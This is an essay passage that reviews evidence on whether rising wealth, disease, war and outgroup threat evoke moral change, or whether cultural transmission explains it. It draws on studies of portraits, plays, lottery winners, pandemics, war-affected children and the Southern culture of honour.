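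The lack of a trend in trust is harder to interpret. The theory predicts that safer people trust one another more and powerful institutions less. The scale combined both kinds of trust, so the two changes could have cancelled out. The survey therefore gives little information about trust in strangers, which is closer to inclusivist morality than joy or individualism is.

Surveys also can't show that the trend is an "automatism". All 110 countries have governments, schools and mass media, and ideas about personal freedom have circulated in most of them. Finding the same trend in many countries therefore doesn't show that it would have happened without anyone promoting it.

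### Why evolution might link comfort to trust and curiosity

Nicolas Baumard and his colleagues have given a more detailed evolutionary argument. Trusting a stranger, trying something new and investing in a long relationship all mean giving something up now for a possible benefit later. People with plenty can absorb the loss if the benefit never comes, but poor people often can't. Natural selection should therefore have favoured minds that become more trusting and curious as conditions improve.

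Suppose that a forager can collect 5 units of food from a familiar place, while an unexplored place offers 12 units or nothing, with equal chances. Exploring yields 6 units on average, so it is the better choice in the long run. But a forager who needs 4 units a day and has nothing stored would have an even chance of going hungry by exploring, while one with a week's supply could explore safely. The best choice depends on how much food each has stored, even though both want the same thing.

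Dubourg, Thouzeau and colleagues (2023), in *Exploratory preferences explain the human fascination for imaginary worlds in fictional stories*, tested this idea on films. They argued that stories set in imaginary worlds, such as *Star Wars*, attract people for the same reasons that unexplored places do, so people in richer places should like them more. They found this pattern in data on 9,424 films and the preferences of 3.5 million people. Enjoying such stories is not a moral value, so the finding bears on moral change only if curiosity and trust respond to affluence in the same way.

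### Trustworthy faces in portraits

Trust is closer to morality, and Baumard's group has tried to trace its history through portraits. Surveys of values go back only to about 1970, but rich Europeans commissioned portraits for centuries before that and could choose how they looked in them. If cooperation with strangers became more important, more sitters should have wanted to look trustworthy.

In 2020, Lou Safra, Baumard and two colleagues reported that faces in large collections of portraits came to look more trustworthy between about 1450 and 2000, and that this change was associated with economic growth. They scored the faces with an algorithm trained on computer-generated faces designed to look more or less trustworthy. The algorithm judged the paintings from the position of the facial muscles, so clothes and hairstyles, which might sway a human judge, did not influence the score.

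The finding could reflect a change in who was painted, because middle-class people appear more often in later portraits and may have been keener than nobles to look trustworthy. Guillou, Safra and Baumard (2023), in *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust*, therefore repeated the analysis on European sovereigns and their spouses, whose social rank stayed similar. In 966 portraits from 1371 to 1999, the scores rose by about 0.18 for every 114 years (*b* = 0.182), on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.37. This is a small change, equivalent to moving from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile.

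Portraits from richer times also had more trustworthy faces, but this association disappeared once Guillou and colleagues controlled for date. Date alone explained the trustworthiness scores much better than income per head alone. Because incomes rose over time, the portraits can't show that prosperity caused the change. The income figures are also poor for early periods. Russia has none before 1950, so the researchers had to use the nearest available figure.

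They then tried the collection at the Palace of Versailles, which has 2,291 portraits digitised in very high quality. They could analyse only the 764 for which they knew the sitter's age and sex. The scores did not rise (*b* = −0.02), and income made no difference. The sample should have been large enough to detect a change as big as the one in Safra's English portraits. Guillou and colleagues suggest that the dates of the portraits may explain the result, because only 2 percent come from before 1600 and 9 percent from after 1850. This is reasonable, but researchers can usually find an explanation of this kind for a failed replication.

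Even if the trend is real, looking trustworthy in a portrait is very different from holding a moral attitude. The portraits show what elites thought would impress other elites. Earlier painters may also have conveyed loyalty by other means, such as including a dog. Modern monarchs have much less power than their ancestors, so they may have more reason to look friendly.

### Tender love in plays

Martins and Baumard (2023), in *Reproductive Strategies and Romantic Love in Early Modern Europe*, applied the same approach to love. In their theory, tender love keeps couples together long enough to bring up children, and richer parents can invest more in their children. Income per head in England doubled between 1500 and 1800, so tenderness should have become more important there.

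One study examined 847 English plays written between 1550 and 1800. For each play, it counted words such as "tenderness" and "affection" that appeared close to "love", and subtracted the standardised count of words such as "passion" and "desire". Tender love was more prominent in plays from times with higher income, wages and life expectancy, but the correlations were weak, between 0.08 and 0.14. The strongest accounts for about 2 percent of the variation between plays.

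Martins and Baumard found that income per head best predicted the love score 20 years later, while wages best predicted it 9 years later. Later living standards didn't positively predict earlier love scores. This order is expected if prosperity caused the change.

I put limited trust in the exact delays because incomes and wages gave quite different ones, and because the procedure chose the best fit from the 20 years on either side.

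 Incomes and wages also rose together for much of the period, which makes their separate effects hard to pin down.

The French plays gave weaker support. Income per head and tender love were correlated there too, but the correlation was no longer statistically significant once Martins and Baumard controlled for author and date. Income still predicted tender love nine years later, but at some other delays the effect was negative, which the theory doesn't explain.

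The evidence for a link to behaviour was also mixed. Marriages became more common after tender love became more prominent, as predicted. Martins and Baumard had also predicted fewer births, because they thought parents would invest more in each child, but births rose. Births per marriage fell, but they chose this measure after seeing that the original prediction had failed.

A taste for tender scenes is not a moral value, but people did come to hold moral views about love. Martins and Baumard cite historical work showing that before the 1760s, fewer than 10 percent of French couples seeking annulments argued that a marriage needed emotional attachment to be fully valid. By the 1770s, more than 40 percent did. Living standards can't have changed as much in so short a time. Perhaps couples or their lawyers had learned which arguments worked, which would be a case of transmission.

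### Whether values or wealth came first

In the English plays, prosperity came before the change in culture. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020), in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, found that changes in a different set of values came before prosperity in the twentieth century. They used surveys of 476,583 people in 109 countries and reduced 64 questions to two scales. "Secular-rationality" combines weak religious belief, political engagement and respect for individual rights. "Cosmopolitanism" combines trust in outsiders with tolerance of people who break conventional norms, so it is close to inclusivist morality.

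The surveys began only in 1990, so Ruck and colleagues used people's decade of birth to reconstruct earlier values. If people form their values in youth and keep them, the answers that people born in the 1930s gave in the 1990s show roughly what that generation valued when it came of age. This gave a series of up to ten decades for each country. They then tested whether each country's values predicted its later income, democracy, schooling and life expectancy, and whether those conditions predicted its later values.

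Cosmopolitanism predicted later democracy, and secular-rationality predicted later income and secondary schooling, but neither income nor democracy predicted later values. Life expectancy, arguably a better measure of security than income, predicted later democracy and schooling but not values. Ruck and colleagues argue that a change that consistently follows another can't have caused it, but they don't claim to have shown that values cause growth.

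If the result is right, it is a serious problem for the claim that wealth made people more tolerant. But the method assumes Inglehart's socialisation hypothesis and can detect only changes between generations. If prosperity made people of all ages more tolerant at once, as the evidence of change within generations suggests, the gap between older and younger generations would stay the same. The method would then miss the effect, because it averages each generation's answers across the surveys.

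Another worry is that people born in the 1930s partly formed their values in the 1940s, so dating these values to the 1930s would make them seem to come before the conditions that shaped them. Ruck and colleagues checked for this by varying the age at which they assumed each generation began to influence society, up to 20 to 30, and the main results held.

They also propose that these values originated in western Europe and spread more easily to countries with similar languages and cultures. Countries with more people of Germanic-speaking ancestry do score higher, but many of them are also among the richest, so wealth could explain part of the pattern. Japan scores highly without European ancestry, which fits either a response to its wealth or the spread of ideas.

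The two findings about timing don't directly contradict each other, because tender love in plays and tolerance of outsiders may have different causes. Wealth and tolerance could also reinforce each other, as Buchanan and Powell expect, in which case which came first depends on where one starts.

### What happens when people receive money

The most direct way to find out whether money changes values is to give it to randomly chosen people, as lotteries do. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players, some of whom had won hundreds of thousands of dollars, and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won little or nothing. Because chance decided who won, any consistent difference between the two groups is probably due to the money.

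The survey included seven questions about whether certain behaviours are morally defensible. Each extra $100,000 won changed the answers by 0.005 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error rules out a shift towards leniency of more than about 0.03 standard deviations. Winners' views on immigration and globalisation didn't change detectably either. They did become more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, so the survey could detect a change in attitudes when winners had a financial reason for one.

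The result is strong evidence that extra wealth doesn't change adults' moral values much in a country that is already secure, but weaker evidence against Inglehart. Sweden has a generous welfare state, so few winners would have doubted that they would survive. They were also adults, and answered the survey between 5 and 22 years after winning. The socialisation hypothesis implies that a prize should affect the winners' children most, but Brännlund and colleagues studied only whether the children voted or ran for office, and found no effect on either.

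An American trial came closer to testing the effect of relieving hardship. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Recipients' party loyalties, policy opinions and support for democracy did not change significantly. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the trial rules out effects as large as the usual association between higher income and conservative economic views. Comparing rich and poor people can therefore be a bad guide to how money affects them.

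Most of these outcomes are political. The closest to a moral one is how warmly people felt towards racial groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The payments raised recipients' warmth towards their own group and towards other groups by about 2 points each. If financial security had reduced exclusivism, one would expect warmth towards other groups to rise more than warmth towards their own. OpenResearch suggests that the money simply put people in a better mood.

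Three years should be long enough for a switch that stays responsive throughout life to respond. But payments that stop after three years may not make people feel secure about the future, and they don't make a neighbourhood safer. In Inglehart's theory, how secure a whole society feels also matters, and payments to scattered individuals can't change that.

Money may matter more in childhood than in adulthood. Brännlund and colleagues cite a study of a Native American reservation where a new casino led to regular payments to residents. The payments had no effect on whether adults voted, but seem to have increased later voting among children from poor families. This fits the socialisation hypothesis, though voting is a behaviour and not a moral attitude. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) also measures a behaviour, and found no detectable effect of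 lottery wealth on crime in Sweden or the United States.

### Moral values as luxury goods

Money might also affect how much weight people give their values without changing the values themselves. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025) argue in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior* that people with higher incomes base their votes more on moral and cultural issues because they have less need to worry about their finances.

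To test this, Enke and colleagues asked 1,198 American voters for their opinions on five economic issues, such as health care and the minimum wage, and five social ones, such as immigration and abortion. The voters then divided 100 points among the ten issues by how much each mattered to their choice of candidate. Voters in the highest income category gave each social issue about 1.1 points more than those in the lowest, a 13 percent increase from a baseline of 8.4. The association remained after controlling for education, age, religiosity and the strength of people's opinions. But it is a comparison between richer and poorer people, so it has the same weakness as the comparisons that the cash trial called into question.

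Buchanan and Powell also describe morality as a luxury good, but they mean inclusivist morality in particular, which they expect prosperity to favour. In Enke and colleagues' theory, prosperity makes people act more on whatever morality they already have, whether conservative or liberal. Enke and colleagues use this to explain why poorer conservatives have moved towards the Republicans and richer liberals towards the Democrats as incomes have risen over the long run. On this account, a country that becomes richer may argue more about morality without becoming more tolerant.

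## Disease, war and threat from other groups

The explanation from conditions also holds that danger pushes people towards exclusivist morality, which giving people money does not test. The dangers Buchanan and Powell expect to matter include infectious disease, competition for scarce resources and violence from other groups. They predict that children who grow up with more signs of these dangers will lean more strongly towards exclusivism, even if the signs are misleading.

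Danger is in one way easier to study than safety, because countries usually become safe over decades, while epidemics, wars and bombings start on particular days. Researchers can compare survey answers from just before and just after the start, or compare people who were exposed to the danger with people who were not.

Only a study that measures how people treat both insiders and outsiders can distinguish an evolved response to conflict between groups from a general meanness that fear might cause.

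### The parasite-stress theory

The most detailed theory about disease comes from Fincher and Thornhill (2012), in *Parasite-stress promotes in-group assortative sociality*. Parasites and their hosts evolve locally in response to each other, so people's immune systems cope best with the strains around them. Researchers have found at least 124 distinct strains of one *Leishmania* parasite across Peru and Bolivia, and adjacent villages in Sudan have different immune defences against leishmania. A healthy-looking stranger may therefore carry an infection that the locals can't fight off. Strangers may also break local rules about hygiene and food, some of which prevent infection.

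Disease also gives people a reason to invest in their own group. Someone with a serious infection may need others to bring food for weeks. Among the Shiwiar, an Amazonian people without ready access to modern medicine, such help was a major factor in keeping sick people alive.

Fincher and Thornhill conclude that where disease is common, people can be expected to stay close to where they were born, favour their own group and avoid outsiders. Where disease is rare, people who avoid outsiders lose more in trade, ideas and marriages than they gain in protection from infection. They argue that selection favoured a conditional response because disease varies so much between places and over time. The cues for this response could include a person's own infections, the sight of sick people and what others say about local risks.

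Fincher and Thornhill think that people's values are partly evoked by the local risk of disease and partly chosen, from the values around them, to suit that risk. They also allow for some genetic differences between populations. A correlation between disease and values would therefore fit a direct response to infection, a tradition that slowly adapted to it, or both.

Across 65 countries, a scale of family loyalty and religious commitment correlated strongly (0.71) with a measure that combined the burden of infectious disease with the prevalence of diseases that people catch from one another. A similar comparison within the United States gave a correlation of 0.66. The international result held up after controlling for income, the distribution of resources and civil liberties. But the scale did not measure dislike of foreigners or unfairness to them, and people who are devoted to their parents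 and pray every day can still treat outsiders well.

One of their checks is weaker evidence than it seems that people avoid strangers in order to avoid infection. If this were the reason, only diseases that pass between humans should be related to family ties and religion. Diseases that humans catch only from animals, such as rabies, indeed had almost no relationship with either. However, the animal-disease index was also only weakly correlated with how much ill health infections caused in a country (0.16, against 0.76 for the human-to-human index). Anything that goes with being a poor country with a lot of sickness would therefore have produced the same contrast.

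Experiments give some support to the mechanism. In one, people who looked at pictures of others who had pox or sores or were sneezing had a stronger immune response to bacteria afterwards, while people who looked at pictures of someone pointing a gun at them did not. So the body responds to the sight of disease in particular, but this does not show that a person's morality does too.

### Why neighbouring countries are a problem

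Countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands share a climate and much of their history, so they are not independent cases. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. A correlation of 0.71 across 65 independent cases would almost never happen by chance. If the 65 countries amounted to only six independent cases, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in nine.

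Fincher and Thornhill also averaged their data within six world regions to avoid double counting, and the correlation across the regions was 0.89. Averaging can't rule out other causes that differ between regions. The tropics have more disease than Europe, but they also differ from it in climate, wealth and colonial history.

Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018), in *Parasites and politics*, tested the correlations more strictly. They examined eight cultural traits that earlier researchers had linked to parasites, across 50 countries, and corrected for the similarity expected from the countries' distance apart and how closely related their main languages are. Seven of the eight traits correlated with disease before this correction, which greatly weakened some of the links. On an index of historical disease, the coefficient for democracy shrank from −8.8 to −0.6, which is indistinguishable from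 zero. On the index that Fincher and Thornhill used, it shrank by only about a quarter.

Cultural traits are also correlated with one another, so a link between disease and one trait can produce apparent links with the others. After Bromham and colleagues accounted for this, only traditionalism, religiosity and collectivism were still independently linked to disease. They also found that disease did not predict these three better than other features of a country did. For example, adding disease to a model that already included a measure of biodiversity did not improve its predictions of traditionalism.

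Hardly anyone thinks that having many animal species makes people traditional. Both measures probably stand in for something else about tropical countries, although biodiversity could also stand in for disease, since places with more species tend to have more parasites. The result doesn't refute the parasite-stress theory, but it does make these correlations very weak evidence for it. *Cross-cultural correlations must be interpreted with caution*, a Cambridge University Press blog post, reports that parasites correlate with how many men wear beards, but so do alcohol consumption, population size and the number of nurses and midwives.

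### Following tradition or avoiding strangers

If disease affects values, it may do so because local customs about food and washing protect people, in which case disease should make people stricter about tradition. Or it may do so because strangers carry unfamiliar germs, in which case disease should make people hostile to other groups. Tybur, Inbar and colleagues (2016) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Parasite Stress and Pathogen Avoidance Relate to Distinct Dimensions of Political Ideology*, using a survey of 11,501 people in 30 countries.

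In one study, disease levels across countries had a correlation of 0.70 with traditionalism, which is support for keeping to established customs, and −0.06 with social dominance orientation, which is support for some groups ranking above others. Social dominance orientation is more closely associated than traditionalism with prejudice against other ethnic and racial groups. Individuals who were more easily disgusted by signs of infection were slightly more traditional (a correlation of 0.10) and hardly any more in favour of group hierarchy (0.04).

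The correlation of 0.70 is open to all the objections above. The figure of −0.06 is more informative, because if disease made people want barriers between groups, there should be at least a raw correlation. Fincher and Thornhill also expected disgust to link local disease to values, but people in countries with more disease were barely more easily disgusted (a correlation of 0.18, within the range of chance for 30 countries).

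Traditionalism is also associated with prejudice, but mainly against people who break a society's own rules, such as atheists, drug users and gay people. So if falling rates of disease contributed to recent moral change, they are more likely to have contributed to the acceptance of homosexuality than to warmer attitudes to immigrants.

### What COVID-19 changed

The COVID-19 pandemic brought a large and sudden change in the threat of disease, which comparisons between countries can't provide. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans' Endorsement of Moral Foundations* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports on 237 Americans whom the researchers happened to have asked, before the pandemic, how much they relied on five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, respect for authority, loyalty to the group, and purity. The researchers asked the same people again in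 the spring of 2020. They expected authority, loyalty and purity to matter more than before, especially to liberals and to people who were worried about the virus.

None of the five moral concerns in moral foundations theory changed consistently, even among the most worried people. The theory holds that one of them, purity, evolved as a defence against disease, yet its importance could have risen by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 5. The test was somewhat less demanding than it sounds, because the 73 people who answered the full questionnaire did so again between 12 and 15 March, when most Americans had yet to see a case.

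Other studies that Vartanova and colleagues review did find small changes. In Poland, support for obedience and convention rose by about 0.15 standard deviations, and so did prejudice against gay people. In Britain, support for obedience and convention rose by about 0.05. Approval of group hierarchy didn't change in either country. Tybur and colleagues found the same pattern when comparing countries, but these studies followed people over time, which makes the pattern much more believable.

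Feelings about particular groups did change. Every year, the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study asks a large panel of people how warmly they feel towards various groups. *The anatomy of prejudice during pandemic lockdowns* (Kempthorne, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,648 members who answered during the first lockdown with 28,679 who had answered in the months before it, adjusting for everyone's answers from the previous year. The comparison comes close to an experiment because when people answer has little to do with their prejudices.

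Warmth towards Chinese people was 0.11 standard deviations lower during lockdown, equivalent to a move from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. Warmth also fell towards immigrants (0.10), refugees (0.09), Indians (0.08), Muslims (0.07) and people with mental illness (0.07). It did not detectably change towards Māori, Pacific peoples, elderly people or overweight people. Warmth towards New Zealanders of European descent, who made up over four fifths of the sample, did not rise.

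The virus had no particular connection with Muslims or refugees, so this looks more like a general cooling towards people seen as foreign than a precise response to a source of infection. Kempthorne and colleagues counted answers only until the lockdown ended, so their result doesn't show how long the cooling lasted. Several studies elsewhere found more prejudice against immigrants or foreign residents, for example in Greece, Italy and South Korea. But attitudes to immigrants in California and to asylum seekers among a group of German men became more favourable, perhaps because people felt they were facing the pandemic together.

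If acceptance of some group rises from 30 to 60 percent of a population over a generation, and attitudes follow a bell curve, the average attitude shifts by about 0.78 standard deviations. The largest pandemic effects here are at most a fifth of that. Decades of lower disease could have a larger effect than a few frightening months did, but nobody has shown that they do.

### War and equal shares

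The best evidence on war comes from games that researchers ran with survivors. For *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases*, Bauer, Cassar and colleagues (2014) tested 543 children aged 3 to 12 in Georgia, six months after the country's one-week war with Russia. They also tested 586 adults in 21 villages in Sierra Leone, about a decade after the end of a civil war that killed more than 50,000 people and drove half the population from their homes.

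People who have been through a war, such as army volunteers, may differ from people who haven't in ways the war didn't cause. Bauer and colleagues chose these wars because the violence in them struck people almost at random. Most of the fighting in Georgia was shelling and bombing, by soldiers who didn't know the population and had only a week to target particular people. In both countries the victims resembled their neighbours in age, family size and similar respects. The results also held when the researchers compared only children at the same school or villagers in the same village.

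In Georgia each child made two choices that mattered here. In the sharing game the child could take one prize and give one to another child, or keep two and give none. In the envy game the child could take one and give one, or take two and give *three*. For some children the partner was an unnamed classmate, and for others an unknown child at a different Georgian school. (The partners were never Russian, so the games say nothing about feelings towards the enemy.)

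The table gives the results for children aged 7 to 12. "Displaced" means children who had experienced the war and were still living away from home. The last row is the total a partner would have received on average from one round of each game.

| | Classmate, child unaffected | Classmate, child displaced | Other school, child unaffected | Other school, child displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split in the sharing game | 49% | 68% | 51% | 32% |
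| Equal split in the envy game | 25% | 58% | 43% | 32% |
| Prizes for the partner, both games | 2.99 | 2.52 | 2.65 | 2.68 |

In the sharing game, unaffected children treated classmates and strangers alike, while displaced children were twice as likely to share with a classmate as with a stranger. The evolutionary account predicts this pattern. Fear or misery is a less likely explanation, because it should have made children less generous to everyone. Displaced children were 19 points more likely than unaffected children to share with a classmate and 19 points less likely to share with a stranger. Either difference alone could be chance, but the larger gap between classmates and strangers among displaced children probably isn't (*p* = 0.03).

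But in the envy game, a child who chooses equality gives up one prize so that the classmate gets two fewer. Displaced children did this far more often, and on average their classmates ended up with fewer prizes than the classmates of unaffected children. Strangers got about the same whether they were paired with displaced or unaffected children. The same calculation for Sierra Leone, using people who were between 7 and 20 during the civil war, shows that the gain and the loss for a fellow villager nearly cancel out.

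So war seems to have made people care more about equality within their own group. Calling this greater generosity would be misleading, because the proportion of children who always chose what was best for a classmate didn't rise, even though the proportion who always chose what was best for themselves fell from 35 to 8 percent. When asked why she had turned down the larger prizes, one Georgian girl said, "If all have equal amounts, they probably won't fight." Bauer and colleagues similarly suggest that equality keeps a group from splitting when it needs to be large and united.

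It is unclear whether war changed the children's motives directly or made them more attentive to their community's norms. If war made them more attentive, and so led them to absorb more of those norms, then conditional expression and cultural transmission would each explain part of the moral change in the same children.

Other research supports the general finding. In Burundi, people who had experienced more violence shared more with their neighbours. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) review evidence from many wars in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* and conclude that violence tends to leave people more cooperative locally and more active in their communities. They find only "some indication" that the change is limited to insiders.

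### Whether age matters

Among people in Sierra Leone who were 7 to 20 during the war, those most affected by it were 26 percentage points more likely than those least affected to split equally with a fellow villager in the sharing game, and 31 points more likely in the envy game. Among people who were older during the war, the differences were 17 points in the sharing game and 4 points in the envy game. In Georgia, children aged 3 to 6 showed no effect.

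A change that lasts for a decade in people who were young during a war, and is weak in others, looks like a developmental switch, but Inglehart's socialisation hypothesis would predict roughly the same pattern. The evidence for the age window is also thinner than the headline ages suggest. Its lower edge comes only from Georgia and its upper edge only from Sierra Leone, where an upper limit of 21 fits the data almost as well. In the younger Sierra Leonean group, the comparison of the worst-affected with the least-affected people who played with a fellow villager rests on only 58 people. Everyone there was tested at about the same time, so those who had been young in the war were also the youngest when tested, which makes age at exposure hard to separate from current age.

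Older people also respond to war. Researchers ran ultimatum games in Israel before, during and after the 2006 conflict with Hezbollah. During the fighting, senior citizens became more willing to punish people who didn't cooperate and to reward people who did, but the effect disappeared afterwards. Together, the two findings suggest that war has temporary effects at any age but lasting effects mostly on the young. This pattern matches the decline in plasticity that Fawcett and Frankenhuis expect in fairly stable environments, but establishing it would require a study that tested young and old people from the same war several times.

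### Terrorist attacks

Terrorism comes closest to the threat Buchanan and Powell have in mind, since an attack by members of one group on another is a very clear cue. Vartanova and colleagues describe a study that surveyed representative samples of the British population before and after the London bombings of July 2005. After the bombings, liberals attached slightly more importance to loyalty to Britain and less to equality for all groups in Britain. The change was only a fraction of the difference between liberals and conservatives.

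An evolved response to conflict should produce this combination, which concerns moral principles directly, unlike games with prizes. In a separate laboratory experiment, liberals who wrote about the attacks of 11 September 2001 came to rely more on loyalty, authority and purity. However, *The "Labeled" Side of COVID-19 in India* mentions a study which found that Americans became more conservative after those attacks, whether they had started out liberal or conservative.

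After the London bombings, people learned that they were in more danger than they had thought, and they also heard politicians, clergy and newspapers explain what loyalty and fairness required. Surveys taken before and after the bombings can't separate the effects of the two. The writing experiment does better, because nobody told the participants what was right, but it probably works by reminding people of arguments they heard at the time as well as of the danger.

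### When prejudice comes first

Much of the research on threat relies on people's reports of how threatened they feel. Buchanan and Powell cite a 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Riek, Mania and Gaertner on threat and attitudes towards other groups. It is well established that people who feel more threatened by a group think worse of it. It is less clear whether the feeling of threat causes the dislike, since disliking a group can also lead people to believe that it is dangerous.

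A correlation between feeling threatened and being prejudiced can be very misleading about whether threat causes prejudice. Suppose that half of 100 people are prejudiced against immigrants and that nothing will change their minds. If 35 of the 50 prejudiced people say immigrants are a threat, as do 15 of the other 50, a survey would find that 70 percent of those who feel threatened are prejudiced, compared with 30 percent of those who don't, even though removing the threat would not make anyone less prejudiced.

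Many surveys from the pandemic have this weakness. For example, *American prejudice during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that in May 2020 the Americans who worried most about infection also favoured their own group most and were most prejudiced against others. But the study had no measurements from before the pandemic, so these people may already have had those attitudes.

Following the same people as the threat changes is a better method, and it often shows a weaker link. In the British study of obedience and convention, perceived threat explained only about 5 percent of the variation in how much people changed, and actual exposure to the virus explained none. In the Netherlands, worry about the disease faded between 2020 and 2022 without any matching change in attitudes to immigrants. *Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme coincide with reductions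 in outgroup avoidance (but not prejudice)* reports that as vaccination made people feel safer, they became less inclined to avoid immigrants but didn't like them any better.

That last result is important for anyone who hopes that safety alone will undo hostility. Avoiding people may be a precaution that stops when the danger does, while disliking them may be harder to shift. (It's also possible that the pandemic had never raised prejudice in Britain, in which case there was nothing to undo.)

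### Insiders, outsiders and one dial

Among these cues, the evidence for a causal effect is strongest for war, because shells and raids hit people almost at random. The New Zealand data are reasonable evidence that a pandemic makes people slightly cooler towards foreigners. The evidence that high rates of disease make whole societies exclusivist consists of little more than correlations, which other features of those societies explain equally well.

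The cues also have different effects. In Sierra Leone, war changed how people treated fellow villagers but had no detectable effect on how they treated strangers. In New Zealand, the pandemic lowered warmth towards outsiders but did not change warmth towards the majority group. Only the displaced Georgian children and the London liberals changed how they responded to both insiders and outsiders. Buchanan and Powell expect favouritism towards insiders to vary less with circumstances than hostility to outsiders, but Sierra Leone is a clear exception.

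This is a problem for the idea of a single dial running from exclusivist to inclusivist morality. If there were only one, a threat that turned it should change how people treat both insiders and outsiders. People seem more likely to have several partly separate responses: insisting on equal shares and cooperation when their community is under attack, keeping to custom when disease is present, and becoming less warm towards foreigners when life becomes uncertain. In the formula *A* = *f*(*M*, *C*), *A* would then have to be a list of attitudes, each with its own reaction norm, and some might not respond to a given danger at all.

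The evidence is weakest on how long each response lasts. The displaced children in Georgia were still displaced when they took part, six months after the war, so their choices could reflect either the war or their living conditions at the time. The youngest of those who showed the effect are now in their mid-twenties. If the war set a developmental switch, they should still insist on equal shares within their own group more than people unaffected by the war, wherever they live now. If they were only reacting to their circumstances, those who have since led settled lives should insist on equal shares no more than anyone else.

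## What conditional expression leaves unexplained

War changed how children in Georgia divided prizes, so at least some moral attitudes respond to conditions. Explaining the large moral changes of recent decades by conditions takes a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The change took a few decades at most, which is too fast for genetic change.
2. It followed a change in conditions, such as greater wealth or safety.
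3. People share a fixed, evolved psychology that responds to such conditions.
4. Therefore the new conditions evoked the change, and people did not learn it from one another.

The premise about speed is hard to dispute, but it proves little, because ideas can also spread within a few decades. The premise about conditions is true of many countries, though Ruck and colleagues found cases in which values seemed to change before wealth did. The premise about psychology is well supported for war but much less so for disease and money.

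Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula *A* = *f*(*M*, *C*) leaves out what people learn from one another. Call that *L*, so that *A* = *f*(*M*, *C*, *L*). If *M* stays the same and *A* changes, then *C*, *L* or both changed. The argument shows that *C* changed, but its conclusion also requires that *L* stayed the same or made no difference. That is hard to believe of any country that has grown rich, since such countries also acquire more schools, newspapers, broadcasters and foreign contacts.

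### Honour without herds

In a "culture of honour", a man must answer an insult or a theft with violence or lose his standing. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that the American South has such a culture because herders from Ulster and the Anglo-Scottish border, known as the Scots-Irish, settled there in the eighteenth century. Livestock are easy to steal, and where there is no sheriff, a reputation for violence helps protect a herd.

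An evolved response could produce this pattern. The psychologist Todd Shackelford has proposed that all humans have a "reputation maintenance mechanism", which makes people quicker to fight where losing face means losing property. Linquist, in *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?*, points out that such a theory makes a risky prediction. If everyone already has the capacity, attitudes should change soon after a people changes its way of life, since nobody has to invent or spread anything.

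Few Southerners now live by herding, and the South has long had courts and police, but Southerners still react more strongly to insults. In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues had an accomplice bump into male students at the University of Michigan and swear at them. Students raised in the North hardly reacted. Those from the South showed more anger and had higher cortisol and testosterone, according to the university's Institute for Social Research. The students now lived in the same place, so their current surroundings can't easily explain the difference. Their childhoods might, either because of conditions in the South or because of what their parents taught them. Linquist notes that Southerners encourage their children to meet bullying with violence, while Northerners tell theirs not to retaliate.

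The difference also appears online, where insults don't put anyone's cattle at risk. Kim and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Observing the Southern US Culture of Honor Using Large-Scale Social Media Analysis*, used a language model to label posts and found that users from the South were more likely to retaliate.

Grosjean's *A History of Violence* (2014) provides better evidence. The Scots-Irish also settled in the North, where they were a larger share of the population than in the Deep South. Only some counties had strong public institutions early on. Grosjean measured this by the county's age, because counties ran the courts, sheriffs and jails, and by its newspapers per head in 1840. She could therefore compare the effects of settlers and institutions on homicide rates between 2000 and 2007.

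| | Weak institutions, few Scots-Irish | Weak institutions, many Scots-Irish | Strong institutions, many Scots-Irish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if conditions alone matter | High homicide | High homicide | Low homicide |
| Expected if ancestry alone matters | Low homicide | High homicide | High homicide |
| What Grosjean found | Low homicide | High homicide | Low homicide |

In an average county, one extra percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers in 1790 was associated with a homicide rate 18 percent higher two centuries later. For a hypothetical county as new as the newest in the sample and with the fewest newspapers, the figure was 54 percent. For the oldest county with the most newspapers, the association was negative. These estimates control for poverty, education, inequality and the historical presence of slavery. Grosjean cautions that something else about the counties with weak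 institutions might still explain the pattern.

She argues that parents passed the code of honour on where it was useful. On this account, conditions matter a good deal, but they work by selecting which traditions survive. Weak institutions didn't make people violent where nobody had brought the code with them. Ancestry alone didn't make people violent either, which also counts against a simple genetic explanation. *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, a computer simulation, similarly found that honour cultures survive when the authorities are ineffective.

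The code is now fading. Grosjean found that the influence of Scots-Irish settlement on homicide was much greater at the start of the twentieth century and has declined steadily since the early 1980s. Among people born before 1953, those of Scots-Irish ancestry in the Deep South were more likely to keep a gun at home and had less confidence in the Supreme Court. These differences were too small to detect among people born later. Southern institutions improved gradually, so it is hard to say exactly how far attitudes lagged behind them. But a lifelong switch should have adjusted within a few years, and a developmental switch within a generation or two. Buchanan and Powell call the delay inertia, and suggest that Northerners moving south, bringing a different morality with them, have probably done much to make the region's morality more inclusive.

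### Rules that people inherit from their culture

Herders have lived on most continents, not only in the South. Cao, Enke and colleagues (2025), in *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, compared language groups within the same country whose ancestors relied on herding to different degrees. Groups whose ancestors relied on it more have more armed conflict today, and people in districts with more herding ancestry say they are more willing to take revenge.

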